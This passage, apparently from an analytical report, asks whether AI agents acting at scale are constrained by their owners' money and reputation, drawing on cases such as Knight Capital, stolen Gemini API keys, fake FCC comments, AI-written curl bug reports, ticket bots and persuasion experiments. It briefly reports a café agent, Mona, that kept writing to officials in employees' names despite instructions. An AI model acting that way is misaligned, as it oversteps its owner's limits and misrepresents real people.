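Knight's accident happened a year after a rule intended to prevent such accidents took effect. The *market access rule* (Rule 15c3-5) requires brokers that can trade directly on an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to reject an order before it reaches the market if it would take the broker or one of its customers over a preset credit or capital threshold. This cap applies to the total, so a broker cannot comply by limiting each order separately.

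*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) also requires controls that reject orders which look like mistakes, including duplicates and orders of an abnormal price or size, either one at a time or "over a short period of time". The last phrase is close to a pace limit. The SEC criticised Knight for not comparing the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it. Even a simple comparison would have shown that 212 orders had become millions.

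Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity without any checks, a practice known as naked access. The broker was legally responsible for trades it could not see. An owner who gives agents a card number and leaves them unsupervised has made much the same arrangement. The rule ended naked access by requiring brokers to control the financial checks themselves rather than rely on a customer's assurance that it has its own. The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

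Brokers can choose their own thresholds but must be able to justify them. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff explain that a broker with separate control systems for different exchanges must coordinate them. Otherwise, each system could approve orders that together exceed what the broker can afford. A thousand virtual cards could overspend an account in the same way if nobody compared their combined limit with the balance. The staff also accept manual checks for orders that people handle entirely by hand, from telephone call to trade, but the checks must be automatic if any electronic system helps carry out the trade.

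Knight had limits for some of its trading groups, but they counted only completed trades, not orders already on their way to the market. It had no automatic firm-wide cap. In the first case brought under the rule, the SEC fined Knight $12 million, much less than the $461 million it lost.

A working cap would have limited Knight's loss, though it would not have prevented the mistake. Thresholds have to be high enough for ordinary business, and $100 million might have been reasonable for a firm of Knight's size. At its average rate, the faulty program would have reached that threshold in about 40 seconds. If Knight had then lost the same 7% of its position, it would have lost about $7 million. But the rule requiring a hard cap had already applied to Knight for a year, so a legal duty to have one does not guarantee that it exists.

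### An $82,000 bill on a $180 account

Cloud providers, which rent out computing power and AI models over the internet, often bill customers after they use the service. A customer's program sends the provider an *API key*, a string of characters that identifies which account to bill. Anyone who gets hold of the key can run up charges on that account.

In February 2026 someone used the API key of a three-developer software company in Mexico to generate text and images with Google's Gemini models. The company normally spent about $180 a month. The bill came to $82,314.44 in 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*, and one of the developers said it could bankrupt them. The charges averaged $1,715 an hour, a rate that would reach the company's normal monthly spending in a little over six minutes.

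The developers deleted the key when they discovered the charges. Techzine reported that Google's initial reply cited its "shared responsibility" policy, under which customers must protect their own keys. Security researchers found 2,863 working keys on the public internet that anyone could use to run up Gemini charges in the same way. Many were created when developers used such keys mainly to identify a project and could display them on a website without much risk.

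In the other case, from Australia, Jesse Davies, who runs an AI consultancy, had a budget of A$10 on his Google Cloud account and woke to a bill that reached A$25,672.86 (about US$18,400). Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that an attacker found the web address of an app Davies had published months before. The attacker sent more than 60,000 requests, and Google's own systems attached Davies's key to each one. The average request therefore cost at most 43 Australian cents, so a check on the size of each charge would have found nothing unusual.

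Davies's budget triggered an alert but did not stop the spending. By the time he received the alert, Google had charged A$10,000 to his credit card, which then ran out of funds and began declining charges. Another A$15,000 in charges came through while he was talking to Google's support staff. The spending could continue after the card was declined because Google supplied the service first and billed for it later.

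The account did have a cap, which Tom's Hardware gives as $2,000 in one place and $1,400 in another, perhaps because of a currency conversion. But Google automatically raises an account's cap as the customer spends more, and when the attacker's spending passed $1,000, Google moved the account to a tier with a cap between $20,000 and $100,000. This may suit a growing business that would otherwise have to ask for more capacity, but it also means that the attacker's spending could raise the cap meant to limit it. If Google had kept the original cap and enforced it promptly, the bill would have been less than a tenth of what it was.

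Google has reportedly waived Davies's charge. Both reports rest largely on what the victims wrote online. Outsiders ran up the bill in both cases, so they are evidence about billing controls, not about how an owner's own agents behave. Still, a billing system that cannot distinguish a thief's use from a customer's would presumably also let through an agent stuck in a loop, since that agent would be using a valid key.

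### A spending cap that is ten minutes late

On 16 March 2026 Google announced that AI Studio customers could set a monthly spending cap for each project. The cap takes about ten minutes to respond, and customers must pay for whatever they use in that time (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*). At the average rate of the Mexican case, ten minutes would cost about $286, which is more than the company's usual monthly bill but only about a third of one percent of $82,314.

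So a late cap can be nearly as good as a hard cap if the account spends slowly enough. The table shows how much three accounts would commit during different response lags, based on the average rates of Knight and the Mexican case and the rate of the fifty agents.

| Account | Commitments per hour | Overshoot after 1 second | After 10 minutes | After 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini account in Mexico | $1,715 | $0.48 | $286 | $1,286 |
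| Fifty agents buying goods | $20,000 | $5.56 | $3,333 | $15,000 |
| Knight Capital | $8.9 billion | $2.5 million | $1.5 billion | $6.65 billion |

If a limit had taken ten minutes to respond, Knight would still have committed about as much as its entire equity. If it had taken one second, Knight would have committed more than the 33 Account's limit, though a firm with $1.5 billion could easily have survived that.

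The $286 is also only an average. If the thief had worked a hundred times faster, the same cap would have let through about $28,600. Google separately limits how many requests an account can make per minute, and such limits keep the cost of a ten-minute delay predictable. Because customers pay for the overshoot, Google has less financial reason to shorten the delay than if it absorbed the cost.

Providers could avoid the delay by taking payment in advance. If a customer buys $50 of credit and the provider deducts the cost of each request before carrying it out, spending stops at $50, as long as two requests can't draw on the same dollar at once. But the owner's agents would also stop when the credit ran out, perhaps halfway through something important, so some businesses may well prefer the risk of a large bill.

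In the cases so far, someone extended credit because of the account holder's record or position. Some blockchain lenders require neither assets nor standing. They offer *flash loans*, which let anyone borrow a large sum if they repay it within the same transaction. Otherwise, the software cancels the whole transaction. An agent could therefore use millions of dollars for an owner who has almost nothing, but only in deals that return the money within that transaction.

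### Slow traders have done the same

Supporters of the assets-and-standing view can object that speed did not cause these losses. Knight had a $2 million limit but did not enforce it, Google sent an alert when it could have stopped the service, and people working at human speed have bankrupted firms when nobody enforced their limits.

Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore for the British bank Barings, lost about £827 million between 1992 and February 1995, more than the bank's capital. He also ran the office that recorded and settled his trades, so he could hide losses in an error account while the bank's London office kept sending him money to cover them. Barings collapsed, and the Dutch bank ING bought it for £1. At the French bank Société Générale, Jérôme Kerviel had built up about €49 billion of bets on European share indexes by 18 January 2008, although the limit for his whole desk was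 €125 million. He had entered fictitious trades that seemed to cancel out the real ones. Closing his positions cost the bank €4.9 billion.

Leeson and Kerviel were each one person placing orders by hand. In the formula, n was 1 and r was small, but v was large and, in Leeson's case, t was more than two years. Kerviel committed several times as much as Knight's software did. A cap on the number of orders would hardly have affected either man, since a few large futures trades can do as much damage as thousands of small ones. An enforced limit on their total positions would have stopped both, provided their banks had calculated those positions from true records.

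An unenforced limit is the common cause, as the objection says, but the traders had to work hard to keep their limits from being enforced. Leeson falsified accounts for years, and investigators at Société Générale later counted more than seventy alerts about Kerviel that the bank had not properly followed up. An independent weekly reconciliation of Leeson's accounts could have exposed him while the losses were still small. At Knight, no one concealed the software's trades, and senior staff were looking at the position from the first minutes, but they still could not stop the trading in time.

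Speed therefore changes which kinds of enforcement can work. A weekly reconciliation can be enough for a human trader, and a daily total may be enough for one agent that buys office supplies. Software that can pass its limit in under a second needs a check before each order. An owner who goes from one agent to a thousand may also need to replace a daily check with an automatic one, even if no agent works faster than before.

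## What can agents do at volume that costs the owner almost nothing?

A spending cap can block only acts that cost money. Sending a message, commenting on a proposed regulation or applying for a grant usually costs the sender nothing beyond the computation, so the owner's bank has no payment to check. An agent that breaks into a computer doesn't need the bank to approve a payment either.

At $40 an order, a balance of $10,000 pays for 250 orders. At one cent a message, it pays for a million messages. If a person spends a minute on each, that takes almost 16,700 hours of other people's time, or about eight years of full-time work. The balance doesn't limit this because the owner isn't charged for the readers' time.

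Money is also a weak limit when a seller or agency chooses to allocate something per person or by place in a queue instead of by price, as with concert tickets limited to four per customer. An owner with a thousand agents may be able to claim a thousand shares or reach the front of the queue before anyone else.

Those who think an owner's money and standing set the cap can reply that a million free messages may have no more influence than ten, because people filter out, ignore or take less seriously the messages of a sender who floods a channel. Most people never see most of the spam sent to them, and a spammer who wants to sell something still needs a bank to process the payment.

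The reply assumes that receivers are free to ignore what arrives and can tell cheaply what to ignore. Often neither is true.

### Forty grant applications in one round

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, charges no fee to apply for funding but has to assess the applications it accepts. In the past, few researchers submitted more than six applications a year, presumably because a good one takes a long time to write. In a policy notice, NIH (2025) reported evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round.

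Each application names the researcher who would lead the project, and that person will probably want NIH's money again. Even so, concern for their standing was not enough to deter some investigators, who evidently thought that 40 applications would do them no harm.

NIH adopted two rules in response. It will not consider applications that AI has substantially developed, and if it discovers the AI's role after making an award, it may open a misconduct inquiry or end the grant. It also accepts no more than six applications per investigator per calendar year, with exemptions for training and conference grants. According to University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* (2025), a memo to the university's staff, NIH released the policy on 17 July 2025. It took effect with the applications due on 25 September.

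The limit of six applications is a pace limit, and it is much easier to enforce than the rule about authorship. NIH only has to count applications, while the authorship rule requires it to work out who or what wrote the text. The limit is also hard to evade by adding agents, because it applies to a named scientist. Researchers could ask colleagues to lead some of their applications, but each colleague is also limited to six.

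NIH complained that mass applications may unfairly strain its review process. It did not indicate that the prolific applicants had won more grants, or say how many such applicants there were. The case is therefore good evidence that one person can create a lot of work for reviewers while spending almost nothing, but it does not show that doing so changes who gets funded.

### Eight million comments for $4.2 million

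In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its net neutrality rules, which had barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, or charging them for faster delivery. Federal agencies must consider public comments when they make rules (Axios, *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments*, 2021), and the FCC received more than 22 million on the repeal. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021).

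Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. That is about 49 cents each. The money went to marketing firms that were supposed to recruit real supporters with gift cards and prize draws. The attorney general found that nearly all of these firms invented the responses instead (quoted in Common Dreams, 2021).

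Without an industry's money, a single college student in California apparently submitted almost as many comments, about 7.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. He must have used software, because submitting them by hand at one a second would have taken three months without a break.

Neither sender risked much of their reputation. The industry disguised its campaign as unpaid public support, so readers of the comments had no reason to think worse of the broadband companies, and the student used made-up identities. A limit of one comment per person would have achieved little unless the FCC had also checked that the people existed.

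Four years later, the attorney general's office obtained $4.4 million in penalties from three of the marketing firms, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. That is slightly more than the whole industry campaign had cost, which might discourage the next firm, but the penalties came too late to reduce the number of comments in 2017.

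The flood probably didn't change the FCC's decision. The FCC had proposed the repeal before it asked for comments, and it went ahead despite the student's 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality. This fits the view that comments carry less weight when there are so many of them. But the attorney general's investigation found that many of the industry's comments provided "cover" for the repeal, meaning they made an unpopular decision look as if it had public support. Fake comments may therefore help officials do what they already want to do, even if the comments persuade nobody.

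The flood also devalued other people's comments. About four million were genuine, and anyone who wanted to know what the public thought had to find them among four times as many fakes. If an agency responds by giving all comments less weight, people who wrote their own lose influence through no fault of their own. The assets view leaves out this loss, though it is right that a flooder can't gain influence indefinitely.

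### What a false bug report costs curl

The fake comments of 2017 predate current language models, and many floods of that time were easy to recognise once someone looked. AI-written text is harder to dismiss, as the maintainers of curl found. Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, works on it full time, but most of the others on its seven-person security team don't.

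In 2019 curl began paying rewards for reports of security flaws through the HackerOne platform. Stenberg writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the programme found 87 real vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. Somewhat more than 15% of reports used to describe a real vulnerability, but in 2025 the share fell below 5% as people submitted what Stenberg calls "AI slop", plausible reports written by a language model about flaws that did not exist.

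Each report usually took three or four members of the team half an hour each, and sometimes up to three hours each, so even a quick one took at least an hour and a half of combined work. The team spent about ten hours on reports for every real flaw it found at the old success rate, and at least 30 hours at the new one. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, and eight reports arrived in one week of 2025.

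The sender needed only a chatbot and a free account. Curl's average reward was $1,220 at an earlier count, so someone with a one-in-twenty chance of a reward could expect about $61 per report. People who did not check their reports probably had worse odds, but they spent almost nothing on each attempt.

HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects a report as invalid. Stenberg found that this was a mild threat to established users but useless against new ones, who could open another account the following week. Banning people failed for the same reason. LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, reports that he also added a form asking whether the reporter had used AI. Three or four people admitted it, and after that no one did. Public ridicule worked somewhat better but did not end the problem.

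At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports of flaws. Stenberg decided against charging for each report, partly because a fee would keep out some people who had found real flaws. Reporters could still send as many reports as they liked, but without a reward they had less reason to send bad ones.

Curl has had little trouble with bad pull requests (proposed changes to its code). About 200 automated jobs test each one, and the maintainers don't need to look at it until it passes. The reply in defense of the assets view works well for pull requests, because the tests can reject a thousand bad ones without taking up a maintainer's time. But a person who knows the code usually has to check a written report of a subtle flaw.

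### Then the reports got better

The worthless reports had largely disappeared by April, but the volume remained high. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, almost all of them involved AI, and 15 to 16% described real vulnerabilities. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and many other projects told him they had noticed the same trend.

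By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In *The pressure*, Stenberg describes spending almost all his working time on them. For each real flaw, the team has to confirm it, judge how serious it is, fix it, find out when it entered the code and publish an explanation. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were already waiting for the next release, a record for the project. Stenberg's wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his working hours.

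This is harder for the assets view to explain than the earlier flood. These reports kept their value despite the volume, because roughly one in six was worth acting on and the maintainers had to read them all to find out which. In *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg asks reporters to remember that a few overloaded people have to handle everything they send. Following that advice makes each report quicker to read, but seven maintainers can still get more reports than they can handle if ten thousand people send them.

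The reports also made curl safer, because the team fixed every confirmed flaw. But all the vulnerabilities of recent years were of low or medium severity, so the team was giving up nearly all its other work to fix mostly minor faults.

The curl team then closed vulnerability reporting to the public from 1 July to 3 August 2026, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in June in *curl summer of bliss*. Only companies with paid support contracts could still get the maintainers' attention, so access now depended on money, which had not limited the senders before.

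The maintainers rested and returned to work they had neglected. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg reports that one person emailed him about a vulnerability anyway and he ignored it. No company bought a support contract to get around the closure, so he concludes that curl's commercial users were not worried. He thought it unlikely that attackers had benefited but did not yet know.

Stenberg had feared that a month of stored-up reports would arrive at once when the channel reopened, but they didn't. In *Daniel's week* (2026), he counted seven reports in the first week, one of which described a new, low-severity vulnerability. That is only one week, and he had noticed no real decline at other projects whose security teams he belongs to.

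The flood of reports ended curl's rewards, took over the maintainers' time and led them to close the channel for a month. But many people sent those reports, so the case shows more about how cheap acts add up across a crowd than about what one account can do. An owner with a hundred agents could perhaps send as many reports as that crowd, although curl might find it easier to block one sender.

### Four tickets per customer

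Concert tickets cost money, but the owner's balance hardly limited ticket buying in practice. Eric Schneiderman, New York's attorney general at the time, told the US Senate that "ticketing is a fixed game." He investigated the ticket market for more than three years, using subpoenaed documents and data, and presented his findings in January 2016.

The New York attorney general's best-known example was a U2 concert at Madison Square Garden, where each customer was supposed to be able to buy at most four tickets. Consumerist's *New York Attorney General Calls For Caps On Ticket Resale Prices* (2016) reported that one broker bought 1,012, the allowance of 253 people, within a minute of the tickets going on sale in December 2014. ABA Journal's *New York AG says ticket sales for concerts, sporting events* reported that the broker and others collected 15,000 tickets to the band's North American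 shows that day.

Brokers did this with bots, programs that fill in a purchase form much faster than a person can. Like Knight's trading software, the bots worked without anyone approving each transaction, though neither was an AI agent.

Two ticket brokers each bought more than $10 million worth of tickets between 2013 and 2015, using nearly 250 credit cards between them. But popular tickets sell for less than many fans would pay, so a broker could expect to resell them at a profit. WGBH (2016) reports that brokers also collected tickets to free events, which even a broker with no money could have done.

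The four-ticket rule was a limit based on identity, and in principle anyone who holds the assets-and-standing view should favour it. One owner is one customer and gets four tickets, however many agents try to buy. But a website that counts cards or network addresses gives four tickets to each card or address. If it treated a thousand virtual cards as a thousand customers, one owner could buy 4,000 tickets. The number of agents would then matter a lot, because the owner can multiply what the seller counts.

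A bad reputation among fans hardly mattered to ticket brokers either. The ticket site sold to anyone whose card worked, and a broker could still have the seats fans wanted, even if they resented its prices.

New York had outlawed ticket bots in 2010, but the law provided only civil remedies and brokers kept using bots, according to the law firm Proskauer (2017). In April 2016, six ticket sellers agreed to pay $2.7 million and stop using bots, Morris (2016) reported. Eric Schneiderman, the state's attorney general, also asked for a cap on resale prices, which would have limited profits rather than the number of purchases. At the end of that year, Congress made it illegal nationwide to circumvent the controls that enforce ticket limits.

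The argument that each action loses value when agents act at volume does not apply to concert tickets, because a seat is worth as much to the person who holds it whether the buyer took four or a thousand. Nobody can discount a seat the way a reader can discount mass-produced text. The bots directly changed who got into the concert and what they paid. An owner's agents could do the same with medical appointments or restaurant tables if they could book enough of them under different names.

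### Fourteen minutes with a persuasive chatbot

Persuasion is another kind of influence that can cost the owner little. Paying a skilled person to argue with voters one at a time is expensive, while a language model can do it for the price of the computation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well the models persuade people, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

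In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The typical conversation took 14 minutes. Participants then rated the proposal again, and the researchers compared the change with that in a control group that had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

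The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The survey workers in the second group below were among the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters could choose the issues and spend about eight paid hours preparing. Most of them later returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

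| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion against control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Because they changed length and speed together, it's unclear from this experiment which mattered more. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds.

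Within a conversation, then, making more claims did not make them any less persuasive. Participants barely noticed when claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People who say that receivers will discount messages when there are too many of them need to explain why these participants didn't.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

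The effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants made a new decision about donating, four and a half months after the first, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it.

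### Who pays for the audience?

These results are per conversation, and they don't show that an owner with many agents could change an election. A thousand agents holding 14-minute conversations back to back could complete more than 100,000 a day, but they would need 24,000 hours of people's attention daily, and starting more agents doesn't increase the attention available. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly warn that reaching people may matter more than persuading them well, and that platforms can restrict who gets to talk to their users.

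In the experiments, the researchers paid participants about £12 an hour for their attention, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £2.80. The donation conversations typically lasted ten minutes, so at the same rate each one cost about £2 to raise an extra 21 pence. The £1 limit kept donations small, so a real campaign might do better, but a charity that had to pay people to listen could easily lose money even with a very persuasive agent.

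In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) separate persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. In their experiments with 10,417 participants, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements once they had people's attention. Including the cost of getting that attention, they estimated that a campaign would spend $48 to $74 per persuaded voter with chatbots, against $100 with traditional methods. They also thought traditional methods were much easier to expand, because a campaign can buy more television time more easily than it can get more people to chat with a bot.

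At those prices, an owner with $10,000 could persuade about 135 to 208 voters by chatbot, compared with 100 by traditional means. The agents would roughly double the owner's influence at best, and the owner's money would still limit it.

The models have improved since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that in August 2025 chatbots increased support for an immigration policy by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. If the cost of reaching people stays the same, a more persuasive chatbot will lower the cost of changing each mind. That cost would have to fall enormously before $10,000 could persuade a large electorate.

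The estimate also assumes that the owner has to buy an audience. Agents that post in a busy forum, or reply to people already arguing there, may reach thousands of readers for free. Then the owner's money is hardly a limit, and the agents' influence depends on whether the platform lets them post and how long people keep reading.

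## Do reputation and refusals to deal take effect in time?

A platform can stop carrying an owner's posts, and readers can stop reading them. Banks, sellers and customers can refuse to deal with an owner whose agents have treated people badly. The assets-and-standing view depends heavily on such refusals, because they could limit even acts that cost the owner nothing. But people first have to find out what the agents have done, and the agents can keep working until then.

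### What a cheat gives up

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why a firm would keep a promise that no court could enforce. They assumed that managers care only about money and that customers tell one another everything, so a firm that cheats one customer soon loses them all. They concluded that even then, the firm will stay honest only if honesty earns it a profit that it would lose by cheating.

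Suppose a shop sells 1,000 leather bags a year. A good bag costs $50 to make, and an imitation that buyers can't recognise until it falls apart costs $30. If competition has pushed the price down to $50, an honest shop makes no profit and loses nothing when its customers leave, but it could make $20 on every imitation. Buyers who understand this won't pay $50 for any bag, so nobody makes good ones.

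At a price of $60, the honest shop earns $10,000 a year. At 5% interest, that yearly income is worth $200,000 today. It works as a bond, a deposit that the shop forfeits if it cheats. Each imitation now brings in $30, so the shop would have to sell about 6,667 of them before word spread to make up for losing the bond. At its usual rate of sales, that would take more than six years.

If g is the gain from each cheat, a the number of cheats a day, L the number of days before customers find out and V the value of the owner's future business, honesty pays as long as

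g × a × L < V

Raising the price increases the bond, but it also increases what the firm gains each time it cheats. Klein and Leffler show that a high enough price will keep the firm honest provided that a cheating firm can't expand its output too much. If interest is 5% over the time it takes customers to find out, the extra output must be less than 20 times the firm's honest output. They thought this condition was easy to meet, and for a manufacturer in 1981 it probably was.

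This condition is harder to meet if the owner can start a thousand agents in an afternoon, because the extra agents increase a while V still depends on how much business the owner normally does. If word took a week to spread, the bag shop would need to sell about 950 imitations a day, and it might not find that many buyers. But agents that send messages or file applications don't need willing buyers.

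An owner who uses a thousand agents for honest business every day also has more future profit to lose, and that profit acts as a bond. The bond is weakest when an account is new or suddenly does far more than usual. Klein and Leffler argue that a firm's promises are more credible when it has spent money it can't recover, on advertising for example, because that money is wasted if customers leave. Someone who opened a free account yesterday has no such spending to lose.

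### When nobody decided to cheat

This theory is about a manager who weighs the profit from cheating against the loss of future business. At Knight Capital, a program was sending orders by mistake, so nobody made that comparison and the threat of a ruined reputation could not influence the orders.

The same is probably true of many mistakes by AI agents. An agent has no future business of its own to protect. Its owner can tell it to protect the owner's reputation, but instructions don't always work. Andon Labs found this when Mona, its café agent, kept writing to officials in employees' names.

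Reputation can still restrain an agent indirectly, by giving its owner a reason to test it, supervise it and limit what it can do. Owners with more to lose should take more care. These precautions work without delay because the owner takes them before the agent starts, but they cover only what the owner foresees.

### Selling on last month's reputation

Klein and Leffler assume that customers share everything they know, which makes it easy for them to punish a firm that cheats. They note that the firm can gain more by cheating if customers forget, talk to each other less, or are continually joined by new customers who haven't heard about the cheating.

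The economist Carl Shapiro studied this delay in Shapiro (1980), *Consumer Information, Product Quality and Seller Reputation*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. In his analysis, what customers will pay today depends on the seller's reputation, which depends on the quality of what it sold before. A seller can therefore cut costs by lowering quality and still charge for the old quality until customers notice. The version published under the same title, Shapiro (1982), concludes that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards good quality with a lag. In his model, quality settles below the level that sellers would offer if customers could see it before buying.

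This *reputation lag*, the delay before an actor's reputation reflects its recent conduct, has several causes. One is that customers may need time to judge what they have received. For example, a driver may own a car for years without learning whether its frame is sound. Much of what agents produce is also hard to judge quickly, as curl's maintainers found with false bug reports.

Unhappy customers may also leave no rating. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, a study of how eBay buyers learn about sellers, cite earlier evidence that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one. If so, an account's rating will fall more slowly than the quality of its conduct, and a buyer who checks the rating may trust an account that has cheated people who never rated it.

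### A race between the agents and the news

In *The Reputation Lag Attack*, a 2022 summary of his doctoral research at Oxford, Sirur describes a mathematical model of a network of users and one attacker, who exploits the delay before news of bad behaviour spreads. Each pair of users talks at random times, at a set average rate, and shares what they know about the attacker. The attacker gets chances to act at its own average rate, and each time can treat a user well, cheat a user or wait.

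Users decide whether to deal with the attacker based on what they have heard about the attacker's good and bad acts. They accept someone with no record, because otherwise no newcomer could start. A *reputation lag attack* succeeds when a user accepts the attacker but would have refused if they had known everything the other users knew.

The outcome depends on the two rates. If the attacker acts a times an hour on average, and a warning reaches a particular user at an average rate of w times an hour, then the chance that the attacker acts before the warning arrives is

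a / (a + w)

If an attacker acts once an hour on average, and warnings among users also average one an hour, the chance that the attacker acts before the first warning is 50%. If the attacker acts 99 times an hour, the chance is 99%. An attacker who acts a times an hour, when warnings come w times an hour, completes a/w acts on average before the first warning. Replacing one agent with a hundred equally fast ones multiplies that average by a hundred, because users still warn each other at the same rate.

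Sirur proves that an attacker does best to behave well at first, wait while its good reputation spreads, and then cheat until users refuse to deal with it. This order gives news of its good acts the most time to spread and news of its bad acts the least. The result holds only if users give old conduct as much weight as recent conduct. If they discount old good deeds, the attacker gains less from its early honesty.

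When users talk to each other more often, the attacker's position gets worse, or at least no better. The proof covers the stage after everyone has heard about the attacker's good behaviour. Before then, more frequent talk would presumably also help spread the praise.

Finding the attacker's best possible sequence of acts is *NP-hard*, which means, roughly, that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. This is true even if the attacker knows in advance when every user will talk. But it gives users little protection, because an attacker can do a lot of damage with a plan that is good but not the best.

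Sirur then simulated the model to see how much each factor mattered. The attacker's rate had the largest effect on its success, and most other tactics worked better, or only worked, when the rate was high. Waiting at random hurt the attacker by giving users time to warn each other. A strategy of behaving well, waiting and then cheating beat every strategy he had tried before it. A fast enough attacker could cheat the maximum number of times by waiting only as long as news of one good deal took, on average, to cross the network.

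Cleverer tactics helped the attacker less. It did only slightly better when it chose victims who seemed unlikely to spread the news. Seeing in advance who still trusted it helped modestly, mainly at medium speeds. A very fast attacker has less need for this because it can try everyone and loses almost no time when refused.

Sirur's suggested remedies include limiting how fast an account can act and collecting everyone's ratings in one place, as Amazon and eBay do. A central record could get a warning to all users at once, but it would not help buyers who have not yet discovered that the seller cheated them.

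### Has anyone done this?

The simulations support the speed view, but they model an imaginary network in which users act only on what they have heard. When the model first appeared in 2019, no reputation lag attack on a real system had been well reported. Some may have gone unrecognised, because attackers often combine methods and fake ratings are easier to spot.

In an earlier simulation of an online marketplace, the computer scientists Reid Kerr and Robin Cohen found that exploiting the lag was less profitable than other ways of cheating and defeated fewer of the reputation systems they tested. An attacker did better by cheating, leaving and returning under a new name. But their simulation did not test whether an attacker could act faster than news spread from buyer to buyer. Each buyer learned after the same fixed delay whether the seller had cheated, and the information then reached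 everyone immediately.

Klein and Leffler assume that a firm with a ruined name can't start again in the same business under another one. On HackerOne, people who sent false bug reports could start again with a new account. A cheat that can do this for free has almost nothing to lose from a ruined name, however fast it cheats.

An owner whose agents all use one verified account can't escape this way, so reputation will probably restrain such an owner more than an anonymous user, if counterparties check who the owner is. Banks have strong reasons to check, and their long conflict with spammers shows how much they can achieve by refusing to deal.

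### A billion links and three banks

Spammers seldom have a reputation to lose, but those who advertise goods need a bank to collect customers' payments. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced everything a spammer needed in 2010 to turn an email into a sale.

In one example, a network of hijacked computers sent an advertisement for Viagra on 27 October. The link led to a website with an address bought from a Russian registrar and servers in China and Brazil. The payment page was hosted in Turkey, and a bank in Azerbaijan collected the money. The pills arrived from India ten days later.

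The researchers gathered nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010. They used software to visit the linked websites, then picked out those selling medicines, imitation luxury goods or pirated software. Most spammers worked on commission for a sales programme that supplied the website, took the payment and shipped the goods. The researchers placed more than 100 orders with these programmes, and the bank that issued their cards could provide transaction details for 76 of them.

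Only 13 banks received the money from those 76 purchases. The researchers combined the orders with the number of emails advertising each programme and estimated that three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods. They did not buy from every website, so the estimate assumes that all the sites in a programme used the same bank. They found only two exceptions in their purchases.

A bank was also much harder to replace than anything else the spammers used. The table combines figures from Levchenko and colleagues with an estimate that a seller could replace a blocked web address within minutes. That estimate comes from *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up by some of the same researchers.

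| What the seller needs | Cost | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | Under $1 each in bulk | Minutes |
| Hijacked computers to host or relay a website | $5 to $200 per thousand | Available on demand |
| Bank account that accepts card payments | Set-up fees, plus a share of revenue held back | At least five days, often weeks |

A refusal to deal is a strong limit only if the alternatives are scarce. Nearly 40% of the spammers' web addresses came from a single registrar, but if it had refused to serve them, they could have gone to another for less than a dollar per address.

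### Why a bank minds who its customers are

When someone pays a website by card, the seller's bank asks the customer's bank for approval through a card network such as Visa, often while the customer waits. The money moves later, typically within a day or so. A seller without a bank can't take card payments. One large online pharmacy received over 95% of its revenue through card networks.

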